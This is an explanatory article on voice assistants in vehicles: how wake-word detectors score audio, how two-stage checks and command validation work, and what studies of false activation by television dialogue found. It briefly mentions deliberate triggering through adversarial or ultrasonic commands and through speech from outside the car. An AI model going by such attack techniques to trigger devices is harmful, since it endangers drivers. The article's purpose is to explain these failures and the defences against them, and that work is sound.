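# False activation and deliberate triggering of voice assistants, and the risk when they control vehicles

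## How a spoken command becomes an action

A voice assistant is a program that carries out spoken requests. Familiar examples are Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant, which run on phones and smart speakers (loudspeakers with microphones and a network connection). Carmakers now fit voice assistants to vehicles, where a spoken request can operate the lights, windows and wipers as well as the radio. Most assistants start taking commands when they detect a wake word, which is a set word or phrase such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". But the microphone also picks up television, other people's conversation and anything an attacker chooses to play, so an assistant can start up when nobody wanted it and act on words that no user addressed to it. This is mostly a nuisance in a living room, but it can be much more serious in a moving car.

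*DolphinAttack* (2017), a paper on commands sent by ultrasound, divides a voice-controlled system into voice capture, speech recognition and command execution. That division is too coarse to locate most faults. The request "turn off the reading light", spoken in a car, passes through six steps:

| Step | What enters | What leaves | Where it usually runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone and audio clean-up | All sound in the cabin | A digital audio stream | In the device |
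| Wake-word detector | The audio stream | Yes or no: did someone say the wake word? | In the device |
| Speech recogniser | The audio after the wake word | The text "turn off the reading light" | On a server for home speakers; in the car, on a server or both for vehicles |
| Interpretation | The text | An intent: switch off, reading lamp, front left | As for the recogniser |
| Command validation | The intent, the speaker, the state of the vehicle | A decision: carry out, refuse, ask again | Depends on the design |
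| Actuator | A new value for one switch | A dark lamp | In the car |

### From sound to words

The device amplifies, filters and digitises the microphone's signal, and then usually cleans it. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes an assistant that runs entirely on one device and cleans the signal with echo cancellation, noise suppression and automatic gain control, which evens out loud and soft speech. Echo cancellation subtracts whatever the device itself is playing from the recording, using a copy of that sound. In a car, it can therefore remove much of the radio, which plays through the car's own loudspeakers, but a video on a passenger's phone reaches the later steps like any other sound.

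The wake-word detector is a small program that runs continuously. It scores short stretches of the audio stream for similarity to the wake word and outputs a yes or a no. *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers* (2022) explains that smart speakers do this locally for privacy, checking every sound around them but uploading audio only after the detector outputs a yes. Many systems accept a key press instead of the wake word. Some cars also offer a wake-free mode, in which the assistant accepts some commands without a wake word.

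When the wake-word detector registers a match, the speech recogniser turns the audio that follows into text. Alexa and Google Home do this on a server, according to *Open, Sesame! Introducing Access Control to Voice Services* (2021). Some owners of Amazon's Echo speakers could keep their commands on the device until Amazon withdrew the option on 28 March 2025, according to The Star's *Amazon ends little-used privacy feature* (2025).

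Because a car can't rely on having a connection, vehicle systems often process speech both in the car and on a server. The survey *Casting Everything to Online API Services?* (2026) describes a recogniser in the car that handles commands such as climate control, and a server that handles questions that need the internet. Suppliers divide the language models behind the assistant in much the same way. Counterpoint Research reports that Cerence, a large supplier of speech software to carmakers, runs some of its models in the cloud and others in the vehicle.

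### From words to a switch

Interpretation turns the text into an intent, a machine-readable action with its details filled in. The speaker in the example did not say which reading light, so the software has to infer "front left", perhaps from which microphone picked up the voice most strongly. Interpretation nearly always adds such details, which can be wrong.

A voice assistant must also map many phrasings onto a few actions. *Talk to Me, Jarvis* (Henel, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for engineers who direct a driverless racing car from a base station. "Halt the car", "bring it to a stop" and "stop" must all produce the same command. The classifier, a language model small enough to run on a laptop, chooses among 17 classes. Its training data include a class for sentences that aren't commands, so that the system learns to reject them. Before training on racing commands,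 the model classified 27.06% of an 85-sentence test correctly. Afterwards it reached 97.63% on a larger test, or about 8 errors in 337 sentences, with an average delay of 1.39 seconds. The online models the team tried took between 3.38 and 21.08 seconds, but they had no such training and were run on the smaller test. All these tests used written sentences, many of them generated by another language model. The error rate in use is probably higher, because real operators hesitate and break off, and speech recognition introduces errors.

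Even when the system has understood a command correctly, it must still check whether it may carry out the command now, for this speaker and in this vehicle state. This check is called command validation. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a separate decision with four inputs: the transcribed command, what the system knows about the speaker, the state of the vehicle, and the functions available. The decision has seven possible outcomes. The system may execute the command, refuse it, ask for clarification, ask for confirmation, leave the action to the driver's manual control, start an emergency response, or do nothing because the car lacks the function. For example, a parked car may unlock its doors on request, but a car at highway speed should refuse. If the driver says "Turn off lane assist" on a highway, the paper's scheme leaves that action to the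 manual controls. The system would normally execute a command for the reading light immediately.

Validation does not correct earlier errors, but it can stop a harmful action that results from one. Afroze and colleagues assume an accurate transcription. If the driver says "reading light" and the validator receives the intent "headlights off", it cannot detect the mistake, but it can still block the command because the car is moving. In the racing system, the operator first confirms the command by voice, and the base station then runs its own safety checks before sending anything to the car.

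The command that finally reaches the lamp is a new value for a named setting. In cars that run Android's automotive software, programs read and write a long list of such settings. The list published by Android Developers, Google's reference for programmers, includes a headlight switch. The documentation of Qt, a toolkit for building in-car displays, places the headlight switch and the reading-light switch in the same lights interface. At this level, a command to turn off the reading light differs from one to turn off the headlights only in the name of the setting.

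A program needs permission to change these settings. A copy of Android source code hosted by Khadas, a maker of small computers, has a separate control permission for exterior light switches, and the in-car platform Pleos likewise separates permission to read a group of functions from permission to control it. Because these permissions are granted to a program, they determine whether the assistant can control the headlights at all, but not whether it should do so in response to a sentence from the back seat while the car is travelling at 100 km/h.

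According to a comment in the Android interface, in a copy hosted by the e Foundation, the cabin lights may be on because of a voice command while the physical switch is set to "off". The position of a switch therefore does not reliably show what the car is doing, which matters when something goes wrong.

### Three ways to fail

An assistant may wake when nobody has addressed it, which is called a false activation. Engineers report a detector's false activations per hour of listening. For example, a smart speaker may wake when a television character says something that resembles the wake word. The resemblance can be loose. *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers* mentions "cocaine noodles", which can be mistaken for "OK Google".

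The detector can also miss a wake word that the user has spoken, which is called a missed activation. To the driver, this looks the same as a failure at a later step. Huang (2026), in *“师傅停止下雨”登上热搜背后*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a hired car on the island of Hainan whose driver called repeatedly for the sunroof to close in heavy rain. It stayed open until he closed it by hand. An engineer Huang consulted listed rain noise, damp microphones, a poor network and electrical faults as possible causes, only some of which involve the wake word.

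A different failure occurs when the assistant obeys a sound from the wrong source. For example, someone in an advertisement says the wake word and a complete command, and the living room lamp turns off. The detector and the recogniser got every word right, but nothing checked who or what was speaking. Sound from a loudspeaker, whether from television, radio, video, advertisements or phone calls, is called media audio. The advertisement also causes a false activation, since no user addressed the assistant, but the two failures can occur separately. If a driver says the wake word and pauses, the assistant may take a passenger's next sentence as the command. A better detector would not prevent this error. The remedies are speaker verification, which checks whether the voice belongs to an enrolled person, and liveness detection, which checks whether the sound comes from a living speaker.

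Finally, the assistant may obey the right person but derive the wrong intent. In a case that became public in February 2026, the owner of a Lynk & Co car asked for the reading lights to be turned off. The assistant turned off the headlights instead, and the car hit a barrier. Speaker verification would not have helped, because the voice was the owner's. Only better interpretation could have prevented the wrong intent. Once the assistant had made that error, only command validation or an interlock (a fixed rule outside the speech system that blocks an action in a given state) could have kept the headlights on.

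Each of these failures can happen by accident, but an attacker can also cause a false activation or a wrong-source command on purpose. The attacker may use adversarial sound, which a machine takes for a command but a person hears as something else, or an inaudible command, carried for instance by ultrasound, as in *DolphinAttack*. A rate per hour describes accidents reasonably well, because television dialogue isn't intended to trigger the assistant. It is of little use for describing attacks, because an attacker picks the sound and the moment and can try again.

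### Why the cost depends on the action

Suppose an assistant derives the wrong intent once in forty requests, roughly the error rate of the racing classifier. If the request was for a song, the listener hears the wrong one and loses a few seconds asking again. If the same error switches off the headlights at night, the driver cannot see the road, and other drivers may not see the car. Correcting the error by voice means repeating the command and waiting. The racing system took 1.39 seconds for classification alone, and a car at 100 km/h travels about 39 metres in that time. A physical switch is faster, if the car has one and the driver can find it in the dark. Some errors do harm before anyone can correct them, such as closing a window on a hand.

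The tolerable error rate must depend on the action and the vehicle's state at the time, so an overall error rate cannot show whether an assistant is safe enough.

In the survey reported in *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (2023), participants kept more confidence in an assistant after it woke without cause than after most other failures, while missed activations were particularly damaging to their trust. Manufacturers who want satisfied customers therefore have some reason to make the detector wake too often rather than too rarely. This may be the right choice for a speaker that plays music, but it is harder to defend for an assistant that can open a door.

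### How common voice control in cars is

Most new cars in China now have a voice assistant. In July 2026, Huang reported 19.428 million new vehicles with voice systems for 2025, about 84.7% of new cars. The share was 91% among new-energy passenger cars (broadly, electric and plug-in models) and 76% among fuel cars. These figures come from the market research firm ResearchInChina's *Automotive Voice Industry Report, 2026* (2026). The number of vehicles with voice systems rose only 1.8% in a year, and the previous edition, *Automotive Voice Industry Report, 2025* (2025), already put the share at 83.3% for January to November 2024.

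No equally direct figure exists for the rest of the world, and the closest ones come from companies that sell the technology. Cerence (2026) reported in February that its technology was in 51% of cars produced worldwide in 2025, and Cerence (2026) reported in August that the share was 50% for the twelve months to 30 June 2026. Other suppliers compete with Cerence, so the true share of new cars with voice control should be higher, if every car with Cerence's technology accepts spoken commands. Speech Technology's *Drivers Would Use Voice Generative AI in Their Cars, Study Finds* summarises a survey by SoundHound, another supplier, and Big Village Insights, in which 78% of the drivers asked in the United Kingdom, 77% in Germany and 65% in France had access to an in-car assistant. These percentages are not comparable with the Chinese one because they are shares of surveyed drivers, not of new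 cars.

The Chinese figures also show a change in the commands that assistants accept. In 2017, *DolphinAttack* listed navigation, entertainment, cabin climate and mobile phones as the things a driver could control by voice. By 2025, according to ResearchInChina, about 624,000 new vehicles, or 2.7%, responded to speech from outside the car. Depending on the model, that speech can control doors, windows, locks and even pulling in and out of a parking space, so a person in the street might be able to give such a car a valid command.

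Many new cars no longer require a wake word before every command. Continuous dialogue, in which the assistant keeps taking commands after the first one, was present in 66.1% of new vehicles in 2025. Wake-free mode was present in 60.6%, or about 13.9 million vehicles, more than five times as many as in 2023. For the commands this mode covers, the wake word no longer keeps ordinary conversation in the cabin from reaching the recogniser, so later steps must reject it.

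## How a wake-word detector decides

Almost none of the sound that reaches a wake-word detector is the wake word. Apple, Google and the Russian company Yandex have published descriptions of their detectors, which have mostly the same design.

### From sound to a score

The software first cuts the audio into short overlapping pieces called frames. *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* (Saladukha, Koriabkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Yandex detector whose frames last 25 milliseconds and start every 10 milliseconds. For each frame, the software computes the energy in 40 frequency bands and takes the logarithm of each energy. The bands are narrow for low pitches and wide for high ones, roughly as in human hearing. One second of audio, typically 16,000 numbers from the microphone, becomes 100 rows of 40 numbers, one for each frame.

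A small neural network then converts these rows into probabilities. According to Apple, the network in the original "Hey Siri" detector takes in about 20 frames at a time, or 0.2 seconds of sound, and outputs a probability for each of about 20 sound classes. Most are successive parts of the phrase "Hey Siri", and the others cover silence and all other speech.

The output for a single frame is unreliable, because a cough or a slammed door can resemble part of a word for a few hundredths of a second. The Google detector that Gruenstein, Alvarez and colleagues (2017), in *A Cascade Architecture for Keyword Spotting on Mobile Devices*, describe therefore averages over time. Suppose the wake word has M parts, such as syllables, and let p<sub>i</sub>(t) be the probability of part i in frame t. The smoothed value a<sub>i</sub>(t) is the average over the last L frames:

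$$a_i(t)=\frac{p_i(t)+p_i(t-1)+\dots+p_i(t-L+1)}{L}$$

The score for the whole wake word is

$$\text{score}=\max_{t_1\le t_2\le\dots\le t_M}\sqrt[M]{a_1(t_1)\,a_2(t_2)\cdots a_M(t_M)}$$

Within a window of recent frames, the software finds the moments t<sub>1</sub> to t<sub>M</sub> that give the largest product of smoothed values with the parts in the right order. It then takes the M-th root of the product to get a number between 0 and 1. The assistant wakes if this number exceeds a threshold.

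In an invented example, someone says "Alexa", and the three syllables get smoothed values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their product is 0.504, and the score is its cube root, about 0.80. Someone else says a word that begins the same way but ends differently, with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. That word scores about 0.52, because the two good matches make up for much of the loss from the poor one. A threshold of 0.6 accepts only "Alexa", while a threshold of 0.5 accepts both words.

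Apple's detector adds the logarithms of probabilities, which has much the same effect as multiplying the probabilities. It also applies a penalty for staying in one part of the phrase or moving to the next, based on how long each part lasts in training recordings. The right sounds therefore score lower if their timing is wrong.

A single spoken wake word can keep the score above the threshold for many steps in a row, so engineers need a rule for counting activations. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference*, an October 2026 detector paper, computes a score every 0.1 seconds over a 1.5-second window. It counts a new activation only after the score has dropped below the threshold and at least one second has passed since the last detection. Under a different rule, the same detector could show a different number of false activations per hour.

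### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false activations and increases missed ones. When Gruenstein and colleagues set a small detector to wake falsely 10 times per hour of television sound, it missed 1.2% of genuine wake words. At 0.5 false activations an hour, it missed 4.1%. Engineers measure missed activations as a share of attempts, but they measure false activations per hour because background sound can't be counted in attempts. As Apple points out, this means no threshold makes the two rates equal.

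The choice of threshold depends on how many false activations a company will accept. Berol, who managed the certification of other manufacturers' Alexa devices until 2022, gives the limit Amazon originally applied to them in *Measuring Acoustic Performance of Voice Assistance* (2022). A device could wake at most three times during a 24-hour recording. Amazon based the test on the number of wakes it would permit in a week, apparently so that a day of test audio could represent a week of use.

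The threshold can change. Apple's detector has a second, lower threshold. A score between the two does not wake Siri, but it makes the detector more sensitive for a few seconds, so a user who repeats the phrase is likely to wake it. Apple reports that this adds few false activations because the sensitive period is short.

Amazon has used a longer-lasting adjustment. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2020), which drew on full access to the software of a first-generation Echo speaker, reports that the speaker normally accepted a wake word at a score above 0.57 but lowered the threshold to 0.43 while playing music or during a call. This is probably because music masks the user's voice and reduces the score. However, the lower threshold also applies to any lyrics that echo cancellation fails to remove. Many drivers have the radio on for most of a journey,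 so a car with the same rule would use the lower threshold much of the time.

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better network. *MALEFA* (2026) adds a training penalty that grows as precision (the share of detections that are genuine) falls, and grows faster once precision drops below 90%. A larger network also helps, though it uses more power. In Apple's tests, a large network missed fewer wake words than a small one at the same rate of false activations.

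### The second check

Manufacturers save power by running a small network continuously and starting a larger one only when the small one detects a match. In *Robust Wake-up Word Detection by Two-stage Multi-resolution Ensembles*, López, Luque and colleagues (2023) report that the always-on model uses 144,400 operations, while running their stronger model continuously would use 456.6 million, about 3,000 times as many.

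The first stage is deliberately lenient because the second stage can reject a false activation but never receives a wake word that the first stage missed. In *Multi-task Learning with Cross Attention for Keyword Spotting* (2021), the first stage lets through about 21 false activations per hour of test audio. Early iPhones with this arrangement used a network with five layers of 32 units on a low-power processor and one with five layers of 192 units on the main processor.

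Later checks can use more of the recording. In the system that Apple describes for iOS 17, a larger model re-scores the wake word, speaker verification compares the voice with the owner's, and further models examine the whole request. One of these uses the speech recogniser's uncertainty, since a genuine request usually produces one plausible transcription, whereas background noise produces several. Another flags sentences that mention Siri without addressing it.

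Amazon checks for the wake word a second time on its servers. Its *Wake Word Verification Requirements* requires makers of Alexa devices to send the wake word and the half second of sound before it along with the request. The page lists "Alex", "election" and "Alexis" as words that may wake a device falsely. If the server cannot find the wake word, it discards the request and, according to Amazon's *Enable Wake Word Verification*, instructs the device to close the audio stream. Schönherr and colleagues found that the Echo's stream ended one to two seconds after a false activation. A car may be offline, so a second check on vehicle commands has to run on board to work everywhere.

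### Why two checks gain less than they seem to

Suppose the first stage activates falsely once an hour and the second stage rejects 99% of those activations. The detector then activates falsely once every 100 hours. If the first stage misses 2% of genuine wake words and the second misses 3% of those that reach it, the detector recognizes 0.98 × 0.97 = 95.06% of genuine wake words and misses about 4.9%.

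The 99% rejection rate must hold for sounds that have already passed the first stage. Those sounds resemble the wake word more than ordinary speech does, and a larger network trained on similar recordings is likely to accept some of them too. If the second stage rejects 99% of ordinary speech but only 90% of these harder sounds, the assistant wakes falsely once every 10 hours instead of once every 100.

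Gruenstein and colleagues tested their two stages together on 924 hours of television sound and 65,581 recordings of people saying the wake word. The last column of the table comes from dividing their figures.

| First stage: false activations per hour | First stage: missed | Both stages: false activations per hour | Both stages: missed | First-stage false activations that the second stage rejects |
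|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1% | 0.006 | 5.6% | 98.8% |
| 0.8 | 3.4% | 0.006 | 5.1% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 0.02 | 3.8% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 0.02 | 3.5% | 99.8% |
| No first stage | – | 0.03 | 3.1% | – |

Tightening the first stage from 10 false activations an hour to 0.5 cuts its rate twentyfold, but the final rate falls only by a factor of about three, from 0.02 to 0.006, because the sounds that pass a strict first stage are harder for the second to reject. The large detector alone wakes falsely 0.03 times an hour, and adding the most lenient first stage before it removes only about a third of those activations. Most sounds that the large detector wrongly accepts therefore also get past the small one. The exact ratios are uncertain because 0.006 an hour over 924 hours is only five or six events.

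The detector misses fewer wake words overall when its two stages miss the same ones. At the strictest setting, the stages' miss rates of 4.1% and 3.1% would combine to 7.1% if their errors were independent, but the measured rate is 5.6%, presumably because a mumbled wake word often fails both checks. Gruenstein and colleagues aim for this overlap by training both stages on the same data. This probably also leads both stages to accept some of the same wrong sounds.

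López and colleagues combine two models that differ in structure and time resolution to try to make the errors less alike. In heavy noise, the combination matched the stronger model or did slightly better. Apple found another source of shared error in its speech recogniser, which tends to "hallucinate" the wake word because the training recordings contain it so often. Apple therefore added a check that works from the sound alone. *SELMA* (2025) instead uses one model to transcribe speech, check the wake word and decide whether speech is addressed to the assistant. It outperformed separate specialised systems, but a mistake inside the single model could affect all three results.

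Late checks also miss many of the false activations that reach them. Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026), in *Not All Speech Is Intent*, tested a check that runs after speech recognition on 1,309 false activations and 2,358 genuine requests from a commercial assistant. The check suppresses a request when its confidence that the activation was unintended reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, the basic version stopped 55% of the false activations, but it also blocked 6% of clearly recorded genuine requests and 21% of those with problems such as background noise or unclear pronunciation. At 0.95, it blocked no clearly recorded genuine requests but stopped only 3% of the false activations.

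A version that also learns from users' reactions, such as saying "stop", did better at a threshold of 0.90. It stopped 41% of the false activations, far below the 99% in the worked example, while blocking 2% of the clear requests and 6.5% of the difficult ones. The system had learned from errors on some of those difficult requests, so the 6.5% may be too low.

### From one car to twenty million

At a rate of one false activation per 100 hours, a driver who spends an hour a day in the car would experience three or four a year, which few people would complain about. A manufacturer or regulator, however, has to consider the whole fleet. Based on Huang's count of new Chinese cars with voice systems, 20 million cars is a realistic fleet size. If each car is driven for an hour a day, the assistants listen for a total of 20 million hours and wake falsely 200,000 times a day.

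Most of these activations would have no effect on the vehicle, since the words that follow are rarely a command. But if one in a thousand (an invented figure) led to an unrequested vehicle action, there would be 200 of these actions a day.

Published detectors are often tested at much higher rates. Saladukha and colleagues compare theirs at 0.1 false activations an hour, and *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* sets its threshold to allow up to 0.5. In the same fleet, those rates would produce 2 million and 10 million false activations a day. The hourly rates come from test recordings, though, and a car with one silent driver and no radio gives the detector much less sound to mistake for the wake word. Finding out how far the real rate differs requires measurements in use.

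### What changes in a car

Road noise mainly causes missed activations. In a laboratory, Saladukha and colleagues played wake words against sounds that included traffic, a vacuum cleaner and television. With one microphone, their detector missed 26.7% of wake words when the noise had ten times the power of the voice, and 95.3% when it had a hundred times. Noise cancellation with several microphones reduced the miss rates to 0.1% and 16.8%.

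The improvement did not carry over directly to recordings from users' homes. At 0.1 false activations an hour, the detector missed 7.5% of wake words without noise cancellation and 8.8% with only the cleaned signal. The method treats sound from more than a second before the wake word as noise, so it can suppress the voice of a user who was already talking. This would happen often in a car, where a driver may break off a conversation to address the assistant. Giving the network both the original and the cleaned signal, and letting it weight them, reduced misses to 5.5%.

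An alternative is to run one detector on each signal and wake the assistant if either finds a match. This catches some wake words that a single detector misses, but it initially produced more false activations, so the engineers had to search for new thresholds. A carmaker that installs a microphone for each seat and combines the results this way would face the same problem.

Yandex tested a smart speaker with seven microphones, so its percentages may not apply to a car. *Improved in-car sound pick-up using multichannel Wiener filter* (2025) describes a way to filter microphone signals in a vehicle cabin before echo cancellation, but its tests used a simulated rectangular cabin and artificial noise. Recordings from moving cars would be a better basis for testing, and *CAVEMOVE* (2025) is an acoustic database made for such research.

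Several people talking at once create another difficulty. Microphones at different seats can help establish who spoke, but not whether that person was speaking to the car. *HarmonyOS开发:车载语音* (Jack20, 2026), a developer's guide to voice control on Huawei's operating system, describes separate recognition for four seats, so that a front passenger who says "open the window" opens only the window on that side. This limits the effect of a misdirected command, but the window still opens if the passenger was talking to someone else.

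The main remedy for sound from the car's own loudspeakers is echo cancellation, which needs a copy of the playback. *Loudspeaker Beamforming to Enhance Speech Recognition Performance of Voice Driven Applications* (2025) points out that an assistant separate from the playback system may not have that copy. The paper proposes altering the playback so that less of the sound reaches the area around the assistant.

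The assistant's spoken replies also come from those loudspeakers, and the recogniser may take them for new commands. Jack20 recommends pausing recognition while the car speaks and for half a second afterwards. But a driver may want to interrupt a long reply. The Mercedes-Benz owner's manual describes a setting that allows this, and when it is on, recognition has to keep running while the car speaks.

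### Buttons, listening windows and wake-free mode

The wake word is one of several ways to start a command, and many cars offer more than one. These methods differ in which inputs they accept.

| How a command starts | What opens the way to the recogniser | What can get through by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Steering-wheel button | A press | An accidental press; other people's speech or media audio while the microphone is open |
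| Wake word | A score above the threshold | Similar-sounding words; the wake word in media audio; other speech straight afterwards |
| Follow-up listening window | A previous command or a question from the assistant | Any speech in the cabin until the window closes |
| Wake-free mode | Speech that the software classifies as a command | Remarks to passengers and media audio that resemble a command, at any time |

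No sound can start an assistant that responds only to a button. The 2026 Mercedes CLA has both a button and a wake word, according to InsideEVs' *I Tried Mercedes' New In-Car AI Assistant*. Amazon distinguishes between tapping a button and holding it down. Holding is stricter if the microphone closes on release, because it then doesn't pick up what a passenger says afterward. To use a button, the driver has to take a finger off the wheel or move it to the button, and back-seat passengers cannot use the button.

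A follow-up listening window lets the user continue without repeating the wake word. Amazon's *Functional Requirements for AVS Products* requires voice-activated Alexa devices to reopen the microphone in multi-turn exchanges. Some Mercedes-Benz cars with a driver camera use the same principle when the navigation system finds a faster route. The car displays a question, and the driver can accept or decline the detour without saying "Hey Mercedes". A "yes" meant for a passenger could presumably change the route.

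Jack20 recommends ending a dialogue after 15 to 30 seconds without input. Four commands an hour, each followed by a 15-second listening window, would leave the car open to any speech for one minute in every hour. A false activation can also open a window if the assistant responds with a question.

Developers therefore add a classifier that separates requests from other speech. *Device-directed Utterance Detection* (Mallidi, Maas and colleagues, 2018) describes one from Amazon that combines the sound of the voice, the transcribed words and information from the speech recogniser. It can reject false activations and accept follow-up requests. *Training Intelligent Voice Assistant Wakeup with Controllable Synthetic Conversations* (Sowański and Leszczyński, 2026) describes a similar system trained on 62.3 hours of artificial conversations. The paper reports good results, but the tests also used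 artificial conversations, so the results may not hold in a real car, where people interrupt each other and leave sentences unfinished.

In wake-free mode, a classifier of this kind has to process everything said during the journey. If the people in a car speak 600 sentences in an hour and the classifier correctly rejects 99.9% of them, it still accepts 0.6 sentences an hour by mistake. This is 60 times the rate in the earlier example with a wake word, although both examples use invented numbers. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) explains that detecting speech does not show whom the speaker is addressing.

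Manufacturers can limit the damage by restricting which commands work without the wake word. Mercedes-Benz offers a setting that allows "some commands" this way and gives the example "Next track", which does little harm if triggered by mistake. In China, though, the industry report that Huang cites already lists wake-free mode as a minimum requirement for an acceptable voice system, and some systems apply it to vehicle functions.

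The Jack20 guide says such a system can decide using the speaker's position, words typical of commands and the previous turn of the dialogue. The main danger it names is that the driver tells a passenger they should open the window for some air, and the car opens it. It suggests accepting only speech from the driver's direction, requiring a verb such as "open" at the start, and ignoring results with a confidence below 0.6. None of these measures would reliably prevent this mistake, because the driver is speaking, the sentence can begin with "open", and the recogniser may assign the words a high confidence. The guide also calls for confirmation of high-risk actions such as unlocking a door, which would help if opening a window counted as one.

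The number of people in the car is a more useful clue. Quast (2021), in *Hey, Is Anybody Listening?*, reports experiments by the supplier Cerence on how people prefer to address an assistant. Drivers who were alone found it most natural to give a command without a wake word, while people with company usually called the assistant by name. Cerence's wake-free product therefore uses the number of passengers and the speaker's intonation as well as the words. Quast gives no error rates, and the article promotes the product. It also assumes that a driver alone in the car can only be talking to the assistant, but the driver may be on the phone. The car can allow for a call made through its hands-free system, but it may not detect one on a phone lying on the passenger seat.

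## False activation by broadcasts and ordinary speech

Most published false-activation rates come from companies that tested their own detectors. Outsiders cannot read a detector's score, but they can play speech to a finished product and see whether it activates. Three academic studies published in 2020 and 2021 did this with home assistants. Their results describe older versions, since manufacturers have changed both the devices and the software, and none tested an assistant in a car. The studies are still the most detailed public evidence of how assistants react to television and conversation.

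### Television dialogue in Boston and London

For *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of Netflix programmes, containing more than a million words of dialogue, to seven smart speakers. These were a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod, four Amazon Echo Dots from two generations, and a Harman Kardon Invoke, which used Microsoft's assistant Cortana. The team ran the full test twice at Northeastern University in Boston, in November 2019, and twice at Imperial College London, in January 2020. The London tests did not include the Invoke because Harman Kardon did not sell it in Britain.

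The smart speakers stood in a sound-insulated cabinet, next to ordinary loudspeakers that played the dialogue at about conversational volume. The team had reset every smart speaker to factory settings, so none was set up to recognize an owner's voice.

To detect an activation, the team used three signals. A camera recorded the light that each speaker shows when it wakes. Amazon and Google also keep a log of recordings that the account holder can read, and the team compared this log with the video. The third signal was network traffic. The speakers encrypt what they send, so the team could measure only its volume. For each device, let B<sub>max</sub> be the highest peak of traffic during a week without any speech, and A<sub>min</sub> the lowest peak while the device answered a test question. The team treated any traffic above the midpoint as an activation:

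$$X=\frac{A_{min}+B_{max}}{2}$$

The Echo Dot's weakest activation reached 15.5 kilobytes per second and its background traffic peaked at 8.9, so the two did not overlap, and the threshold was their midpoint, 12.2. The method failed for the HomePod because its background traffic peaked at 145.9 kilobytes per second, while its weakest activation reached only 6.9.

The camera and the log matched for between 96.4% and 99.3% of false activations, depending on the device, so the team based its results on the camera and checked each detection by eye. However, the light is not a reliable sign of uploading on every product. Schönherr and colleagues found that a Xiaomi speaker apparently uploaded sounds that its own detector had narrowly rejected, without turning on its light.

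The team then searched the subtitles from 20 seconds before to 20 seconds after each activation and discarded the activation if the exact wake word appeared. This excludes cases where a character says "Computer" and activates a speaker with that wake word. The study therefore undercounts false activations, because no user addressed the assistant in those cases either.

### How often, and for how long

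In Boston, the Invoke produced 54 distinct false activations, the second-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" produced 53, and the HomePod produced 51. Dubois and colleagues' updated web page lists the rates as 0.40, 0.40 and 0.38 an hour. A household that watched the same programmes once would probably have seen fewer. The team counted each distinct false activation once, whether it occurred in one round or both, and the published rates match these counts divided by the 134 hours of a single round. If no false activation occurred in both rounds, the Invoke woke 54 times in 268 hours, or 0.20 times an hour. Its rate for one viewing therefore lies between 0.20 and 0.40 an hour, or roughly five to ten false activations in 24 hours of television. Even the lower end exceeds the three in 24 hours that Amazon originally allowed for other manufacturers' Alexa devices, although Amazon's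 test used different audio.

The paper's headline rate of 0.95 an hour is the highest for any pairing of device and programme. According to the paper, it came from the second-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" during *Riverdale*. The web page gives the same figure for the Google Home Mini during *The West Wing*, which must be a mistake if the paper is right, because the paper gives 0.60 as that device's highest rate for any programme. *Riverdale* ran for about 11 hours, so the headline rate is based on about ten activations.

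Older figures from the same project still circulate. In February 2020, Dubois and colleagues published preliminary results online, based on 125 hours of television, and reported between 1.5 and 19 activations per device per day. The Independent used the figure of 19 in a headline. The final results roughly halve that maximum, a change the team attributes to a better analysis technique. The preliminary results also included activations lasting 20 to 43 seconds on some devices, but the team later set aside the longest as outliers because each had occurred in only one run.

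In the final paper, the median false activation lasted 4 seconds or less on every device. One in ten lasted at least 10 seconds on the HomePod, 9 on the Google Home Mini and 8 on the Echo Dot that listened for "Echo". The paper focuses on privacy, and 10 seconds of audio can include a sensitive remark. Even a short activation can pick up an unwanted command, because "turn off the light" takes less than 2 seconds to say.

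### The same sound does not always wake the same speaker

After the two main rounds, the team replayed each passage that had caused a false activation ten more times, or twice for the Invoke. Most passages woke the device in fewer than a quarter of all runs. Only a minority of false activations recurred in more than three quarters of the runs (20.7% for the Google Home Mini and 17.7% for the HomePod). The inconsistent passages probably score close to the detection threshold. Each playback reaches the microphone with slightly different noise, and the detector cuts it into frames at slightly different points, which is enough to move a borderline score above or below the threshold.

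Complaints about false activation are hard to investigate. A driver whose car reacts to a podcast may play the passage again for a mechanic and get no reaction.

The Echo Dots reacted less often to the replays in February 2020 than they had in November. Dubois and colleagues suspect that Amazon's detector had adapted, perhaps by building profiles of the voices it detected. Part of the drop may simply be due to chance. With only two main rounds, a passage counted as highly repeatable if it activated the speaker both times, and some passages will do that by luck and then activate it less often in ten further trials. But chance should affect the other brands too, and their decline was smaller. A software update between the two tests could also explain the drop.

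Shows with more dialogue caused more false activations. *The West Wing*, with about 145 words a minute, caused the most per hour. *Narcos* has only about half as much dialogue but caused the most per word, many of them during lines in Spanish. Mumbled speech, heavy accents and singing also seemed to raise the risk. Some triggers clearly resembled the wake word, such as "hey, Charity" for "Hey Siri" or "pickle" for "Echo". Others were less obvious, and team members often failed to wake the device by reading the subtitle aloud. The actor's voice, the background music and the room evidently contributed.

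For nearly every wake word, the smart speakers in Boston woke more often than those in the other city, and no device had more than five false activations in common between the two cities. The cause could be different software for British English or a different room, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

### Eleven speakers and thirteen days of audio

Schönherr and colleagues began measuring in July 2019, independently of the Boston and London team, and tested more products and kinds of sound. They put 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and taped a light sensor over each indicator lamp. Seven of the smart speakers used English wake words, three used Chinese ones and one used a German one.

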